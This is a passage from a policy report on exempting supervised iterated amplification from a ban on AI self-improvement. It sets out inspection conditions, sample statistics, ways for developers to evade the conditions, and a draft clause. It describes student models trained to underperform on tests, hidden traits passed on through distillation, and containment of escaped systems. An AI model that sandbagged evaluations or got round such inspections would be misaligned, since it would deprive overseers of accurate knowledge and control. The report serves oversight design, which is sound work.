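In the middle row, a ban helps both players. Suppose r is 0.75 for ordinary self-improvement and 0.4 for carefully supervised amplification. Two genuine amplification projects would leave each player with 0.2, compared with 0 under a complete ban. Two ordinary self-improvement projects relabelled as amplification would leave each with −0.5. If the projects are either both genuine or both relabelled, the exemption is better than a complete ban only if the chance that they are genuine is above about 71%. These values of r are invented, but they show that a method can be much safer than the alternatives and still not justify an exemption that is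 easy to abuse.

Conitzer's model changes if a second process adds no danger, perhaps because either all such processes end in disaster or none do. With r at 1.5, neither player wants to start first, but once one has, the other may as well start too, since the danger is already there. An exempt project could have this effect if a rival government saw it and concluded that the race had begun again.

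### What would change people's minds

Many of these disagreements are about facts. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. The exemption raises narrower questions that researchers could start to answer.

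| Question | Evidence that should move opponents | Evidence that should move supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Does alignment survive many rounds? | Planted faults fade over dozens of rounds, in models of several sizes | Students become unsafe while their overseers notice nothing |
| Can inspectors recognise the real method? | In blind trials, they reliably pick out relabelled training | They can't tell the two apart even with full access to the records |
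| Would the research spread dangerous knowledge? | Useful safety results come from rounds that add little capability | A published recipe lets small laboratories match much larger training runs |
| Can alignment research manage without it? | Years of other work leave people unable to supervise stronger models | Other methods make steady progress alone |

Better evidence won't settle how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Suppose everyone agreed that exempting iterated amplification would add a 1% risk of catastrophe during the ban and remove a 3% risk afterwards. Someone who wants the lowest total risk would grant the exemption, but someone who believes no laboratory may expose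 everyone else to a 1% risk of catastrophe would still refuse it.

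## What an exemption would have to require

A legislature willing to accept some risk still has to say what a developer must do to qualify for an exemption. The safety argument for iterated amplification is a good place to start, because its three premises can fail in different ways. The first model may be misaligned, H and the copies may together behave worse than any of them would alone, or training may give the student a goal that its overseer never intended. Most of the conditions below are meant to keep one of these premises true. The exceptions are a limit on total capability, which protects the purpose of the ban, and a power to stop and go back, which is useful only after a premise has failed.

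### A person who directs the work

Amplification is supposed to preserve alignment because H decides how to split each question and how to interpret the replies. An exemption should therefore require a person to choose every subquestion and to write every answer or score that a student learns from. A person should also decide whether to start each round, and only after reading the test results for the latest student, so that a single approval could not authorize a script that runs ten rounds overnight.

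Inspectors can check much of this by sampling. If 1% of the training examples had no human direction, a random sample of 299 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Reading 299 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes about 75 hours. To check the decision to start a round, inspectors can compare the time of the signature with the chips' usage logs.

A developer could get round the rule by letting a copy of the model suggest the subquestions while H clicks "accept", and every transcript would still have a person's name on it. Inspectors could catch the crudest version from timing, since someone who accepts 400 suggestions an hour spends nine seconds on each. They could also insert bad suggestions, such as a plan to check a network without checking its routers, and count how many H rejects. These methods are good enough today to show that a person was there and paying attention, but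 they can't show that H understood replies about work that no person could do.

### An overseer that outperforms the student

The premise about distillation is easier to defend if the overseer can catch what the student does wrong, so the developer should have to show that the overseer can do this. Inspectors could give the student and the overseer the same sealed questions, drawn from the kind of work the student is learning.

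This test takes the most work when the student is nearly as accurate as the overseer, which is also when the result matters most. Suppose the overseer gets 80% of the questions right and the student 72%. Inspectors would need about 350 questions for an 80% chance of confirming the overseer's lead, with a 5% risk of reporting a lead that doesn't exist. If the student gets 78%, they would need about 5,100. At 15 minutes of H's time per question, the work grows from about 88 hours to 1,275.

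Inspectors should also plant faults in the student's work, because a higher score doesn't prove that the overseer would notice a bad answer. If the overseer finds all of 29 planted faults, inspectors can be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of faults of that kind, though the student's own faults may be of another kind.

Developers could cheat in two ways. They could make the student look weak, by giving it too little time or training it to do badly on anything that resembles a test. Inspectors could respond by training a copy of the student on a few similar questions and seeing whether its score rises sharply. Developers could also make the overseer look strong, by bringing in a better H and a hundred extra copies on the day of the test. Inspectors could check the transcripts from ordinary training to see how many copies H normally has.

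All of this works only where somebody knows the correct answers. Inspectors could use questions that outside experts can answer and H can't, but they still couldn't check the hardest tasks. They also can't yet measure whether the overseer knows everything relevant that the student knows, which is what Christiano really wanted.

### Limits on each round and on the total

Limiting the capability gain in each round means that inspectors' experience with a student's predecessor is still a useful guide to the student, and that the student has little room to overtake its overseer. But small gains compound, as in the simple model with g and r. Ten rounds of 10% multiply capability by about 2.6, so the exemption also needs an absolute limit on capability.

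Both limits need a scale. One candidate is the time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. In an August 2026 report, IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the doubling time of this horizon for software engineering at roughly seven months. Inspectors could measure a student's time horizon before and after each round and compare the results with both limits.

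A company could evade the cumulative limit by transferring its last student model to a partner, who would apply for a new licence and start the count again. The limit therefore has to cover a model's whole lineage, even when ownership changes. A developer could also pass the test with a bare model and add tools afterwards, so inspectors should test each student with the best tools the developer has.

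Present measurements aren't good enough for a limit as fine as 10%. Time horizons mostly describe software work, and a student could improve far more at persuasion or network security without anyone noticing. The number is also arbitrary, because nobody could show that 10% is a better choice than 5% or 20%. IFP wants careful analysis to set thresholds for risky automated research, so that analysis is still to come. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

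### Independent tests between rounds

In each new round, the latest student takes the role A₀ had in the first, so inspectors should test it for alignment before it helps train anything. The larger the share of misaligned students they catch, the more this testing lowers the risk that builds up over many rounds.

A separate team could test the inspectors by training students with known faults and mixing them in with the ordinary ones. Inspectors who missed most of the planted faults would not be qualified to approve anything.

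A developer who knows the tests can train a student to pass them, so the questions have to be secret and new each time. Developers can also withhold evidence, as Anthropic did from the public version of METR's assessment. Inspectors for an exempt programme should send their full findings to a regulator, even if the public sees less. Khanna's planned bill would similarly have auditors inside each laboratory report straight to a new agency, according to Stan.

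Better access won't improve the tests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) expects contested judgement calls about which models to block, given the state of risk assessment science. For now, failing a test is a good reason to reject a student, but passing is weak evidence that the student is safe.

### Records of which model taught which

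Distillation risks passing hidden traits from overseer to student, most easily when both models come from the same base. Reading the training examples won't reveal these traits, so inspectors need to know where every example came from. For each one, the developer should record the person, the exact model, the subquestions and replies, and anything a filter removed. The record can identify a model by a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. The other conditions also depend on these records, since comparing a student with its overseer requires knowing which system the overseer was.

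An inspector could pick examples at random, rerun the named model on the recorded subquestions, and check whether its replies match the recorded ones. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lists a similar check for chips, in which agency staff rerun a declared job at their own facility. Small differences are normal because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so inspectors would have to agree on how much difference to tolerate.

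Monitoring the chips alone would miss amplification, which is half of the method. The draft's restrictions on chips are partly meant to distinguish training from ordinary use of a model. During amplification, the chips only run a model to answer questions, which looks like ordinary use, and their power consumption does not show that the answers will be used as training data.

H could easily falsify the records by putting a question to an undeclared, stronger model on another company's website and typing in its answer, which would be recorded as H's own. Interviews or a whistleblower might uncover this, and the draft provides for both. Of all the conditions, this one is closest to being practical, because engineers already know how to log their data. Proving to a distrustful outsider that the log is complete is much harder. IFP recommends prize competitions, test sites and a fully verifiable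 data centre to develop the technology for this, which implies that it does not yet exist.

### A way to stop and go back

The agency, the inspectors and H should each be able to stop a programme, and the developer should have to keep every student's weights so that an earlier student can be restored. Under MIRI's draft, governments would give the agency intermediate versions of a model on request, as well as the finished model. Inspectors could test this with an unannounced drill in which they order a stop, time it, ask for A₃'s stored weights, and check their hash.

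Going back one round may not be enough to remove a fault. Suppose inspectors find one in A₆ and trace it to A₃. A₄ and A₅ learned from systems that contained the fault, so the developer has to return to A₂ and discard everything that A₃ and its successors helped write. The tests also missed the fault in three rounds, from A₃ to A₅, and could miss it again unless the inspectors change them.

A developer might keep a secret copy of the rejected student, or retrain it from saved lessons. Khanna's bill would make it a crime for employees to disable kill switches, logging or containment systems, which would at least give them a reason to refuse if asked to do so. Engineers routinely stop training jobs and restore old weights, so current tools are adequate, but only if the student has stayed inside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names infrastructure for containing or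 shutting down systems that have escaped as a promising direction, and calls planning for loss of control "less developed". An exempt student should therefore have no internet access until the inspectors have finished with it.

### How existing proposals would give permission

No existing proposal contains all of these conditions, but several have a procedure for allowing work they would otherwise forbid. These procedures differ most in what happens when officials do nothing.

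| Proposal | Who gives permission | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, for reported training runs | The international agency | The run may start after 30 days |
| MIRI's draft, for special exceptions | Two-thirds of the agency's council | The ordinary limits stay in force |
| Khanna's planned bill | A federal agency, once safeguards exist | The ban continues |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Nobody has to | The model may be used after 60 to 90 days |
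| Anthropic's own waiting period | The company | The model may be used after 14 days |

In MIRI's draft, an exception needs ten votes from the 15-member council, and the agency's director must also judge the activity safe. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none of them has a veto. The ten elected members could therefore approve a programme that the United States and China both opposed. Scher and colleagues avoid this in their paper by starting the council with only those two countries.

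For a reported run, the agency's staff must have access to all the data before training starts. This would have the useful but unintended effect of stopping a developer from getting ten rounds approved at once, because the lessons for A₂ don't exist until A₁ is working. Ten rounds would need ten reviews in sequence, or 300 days if each takes the full 30, and the agency can extend any of them. The rule that a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond is less suitable, because an overworked agency would end up approving the rounds it had no time to examine.

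Iterated amplification would also have to be on Scher and colleagues' list of approved methods, and inspectors would treat any new method as evidence of forbidden research. A laboratory that found a safer way to run a round therefore couldn't use it until the agency approved it too.

The available summary of Khanna's bill doesn't list what the agency would have to check before approving self-improvement, so the conditions above could become its criteria.

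Permission to train is more important here than permission to release, because a student in Christiano's loop can do its work, good or bad, without reaching a customer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposed evaluator, which can't block a model's deployment, with an Anthropic framework under which the government could block or reverse it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants risk assessments for internal use as well as for release. Lifland quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block internal training too.

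### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 also proposes what he calls a speed limit. He points out that AI companies have used models for years to write code and make chips calculate more efficiently, and that full recursive self-improvement is at the far end of a wide range of activities. To draw a line within that range, he would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance its successors. An agency could make the wait much longer.

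Each round of amplification at the frontier would probably trigger the wait, because each new student is meant to help train a better one. Ten rounds contain nine such handovers, so at 60 to 90 days each the programme would spend 540 to 810 days waiting, which inspectors could use for their tests. But the word "significantly" leaves a loophole. If each student is only 5% better than the last, a developer could argue that no single step is significant, although ten steps compound to a 63% improvement. Continuous training is another problem, because the model is never finished and the wait has no clear start date.

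Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, well short of what Amodei recommends for the law (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company regards the wait as an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

Amodei's law would forbid any use that enhances future models, while Anthropic's promise covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). A laboratory could therefore start the next round of iterated amplification on the first day and sincerely say that it does so to make models safer. An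 exemption has to depend on how a round affects capability, whatever its purpose.

Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop altogether, finds 14 days absurdly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, for which the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland is more positive. His model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With a 14-day wait, the predicted delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, which generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

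Anthropic has also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In Lifland's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. For the same reason, halting only the training job in an exempt programme would achieve little, so a stop order should also cover any use of the student as a helper.

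### When permission should run out

Conditions that make sense for today's models may be useless in three years, so an exemption needs an end date or a way to revise it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considered the same problem for a whole treaty, asking what conditions should allow countries to relax its limits. Finke surveyed treaties on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer and found little guidance. None sets out criteria for ending the treaty entirely, and most deal with countries that want to leave early.

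Finke sees a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Requiring the students to be aligned would be accurate, because that is what everyone wants to know, but nobody can verify it. It would be easy to verify that a person wrote every answer in a sample of 299, but this would be much weaker evidence of safety. Companies with money at stake would also work hard to satisfy whatever condition the law set, regardless of its purpose.

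Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits, with a way for countries to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A drawback of a fixed period is that companies can prepare for its end and know exactly when to lobby. This drawback is smaller for an exemption, because if the legislature does nothing when the period ends, the exemption lapses and the ban applies again.

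### A sample clause

The clause below is an example written for this report. Nobody has proposed it, and its numbers are guesses. It would be added to a broad ban such as ControlAI's.

> **Supervised amplification.** The ban on using AI to improve AI does not apply to a licensed programme that meets these conditions.
>
> (a) A person chooses every subquestion and writes every answer or score that a student learns from. A named officer reads the results under (b), (c) and (d) before deciding to start each round.
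>
> (b) On sealed tasks of the kind it oversees, the overseer outperforms the student and finds at least 90% of the faults that inspectors plant.
>
> (c) No round raises the time horizon by more than 10%, and no student exceeds the agency's published limit.
>
> (d) Inspectors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays test each student for alignment. The student does not help train any other model until 60 days have passed and the inspectors have approved it.
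>
> (e) The developer records which person and which model produced each training example, and lets inspectors rerun any step.
>
> (f) The developer keeps every student's weights. If the agency orders a stop, the developer stops at once and discards every model and lesson derived from the student at fault.
>
> If the agency does not respond, approval is refused. This exemption ends after three years unless the legislature renews it.

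### Four programmes under the clause

| Programme | (a) Human direction | (b) Stronger overseer | (c) Limited gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small academic replication | Yes, unless a program stands in for H | Testable | Yes | Allowed, but very slow |
| Frontier laboratory, ten rounds | Yes | Testable only where answers exist | Depends on the agency's limit | Some rounds allowed, or none |
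| Learned predictor | No | Same as above | Same as above | Forbidden |
| Reasoning training called amplification | Usually no | Usually no | Doubtful | Forbidden unless the developer adapts it |

Suppose a university group wants to run ten rounds on an open model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, its members spend 250 hours writing 1,000 answers. If the answers average 500 tokens and the student trains on each ten times, distillation takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, about one five-thousandth of the 10²² at which MIRI's draft would require a report. Yet the nine waits between rounds would last 540 days, and testing the overseer would add about 88 hours of H's time to each round. The clause would also forbid the group from repeating Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiment, because a program split the puzzles. The clause is too strict for harmless research such as that experiment.

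An exemption for every small training run would be too broad. The same ten rounds on an open model with 700 billion parameters would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only 2% of MIRI's reporting threshold, yet might produce a formidable system. The exemption should therefore depend on what the starting model can do. For student models far below the agency's limit, registration and records would probably be enough.

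If the frontier laboratory needs 10,000 answers a round, 25 people could write them in 100 hours each, so it can afford human direction. The pace of progress then depends on where the agency sets its limit. If it allows twice the time horizon of the best model from before the ban, a laboratory that starts with that model can complete seven rounds of 10% each, with six waits between them that total 360 days. By IFP's figure, the industry used to double the time horizon in seven months, so the exempt laboratory could still advance the frontier at up to about half the old pace. Few supporters of a ban would accept that. If the agency instead sets the limit at the best existing model, the laboratory can't advance the frontier, but it could start with a model half as capable and still run seven rounds. That seems the better use of an exemption.

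The clause also doesn't cover publication, so a laboratory that met every condition could still publish a dangerous method. To prevent this, the clause would need something like the controlled class of research in MIRI's draft.

Human direction is the only condition that necessarily separates the version that uses H′, a learned predictor, from the version that uses H, a person. The version with H′ could keep excellent records, and its student could pass every test. A more generous clause might let H′ write the lessons while H checks a sample. If H checks 299 and finds nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. But 1% of ten million lessons is 100,000, ten times as many as the conversations that Kutasov and colleagues first used to change how Claude behaved. Sampling that is adequate for a small human-written set is therefore inadequate here. However, a rule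 that excludes H′ also excludes a model that predicts H's scores. Training by reward is barely practical without such a model, because 100,000 scores at 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours.

Ordinary reasoning training does not meet the requirement for human direction, even if a developer calls it amplification, because the model chooses its own steps. If a program checks only the final answers, the developer will also struggle to show that an overseer finds faults planted in the reasoning. Both problems would be visible in the records.

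A more careful company could pass by hiring people to type one subquestion per problem, such as "What is the best solution?", let the model reason for an hour, and copy out its answer. A person would then have chosen every subquestion and written every answer, and the officer's signatures would be in order. Inspectors could check for this by giving the model the same computing power without H. If its answers were just as good, H was contributing nothing, and the programme was ordinary reasoning training. But Christiano expected H's contribution to shrink as the copies improved, so the later rounds of a genuine programme might fail the same test.
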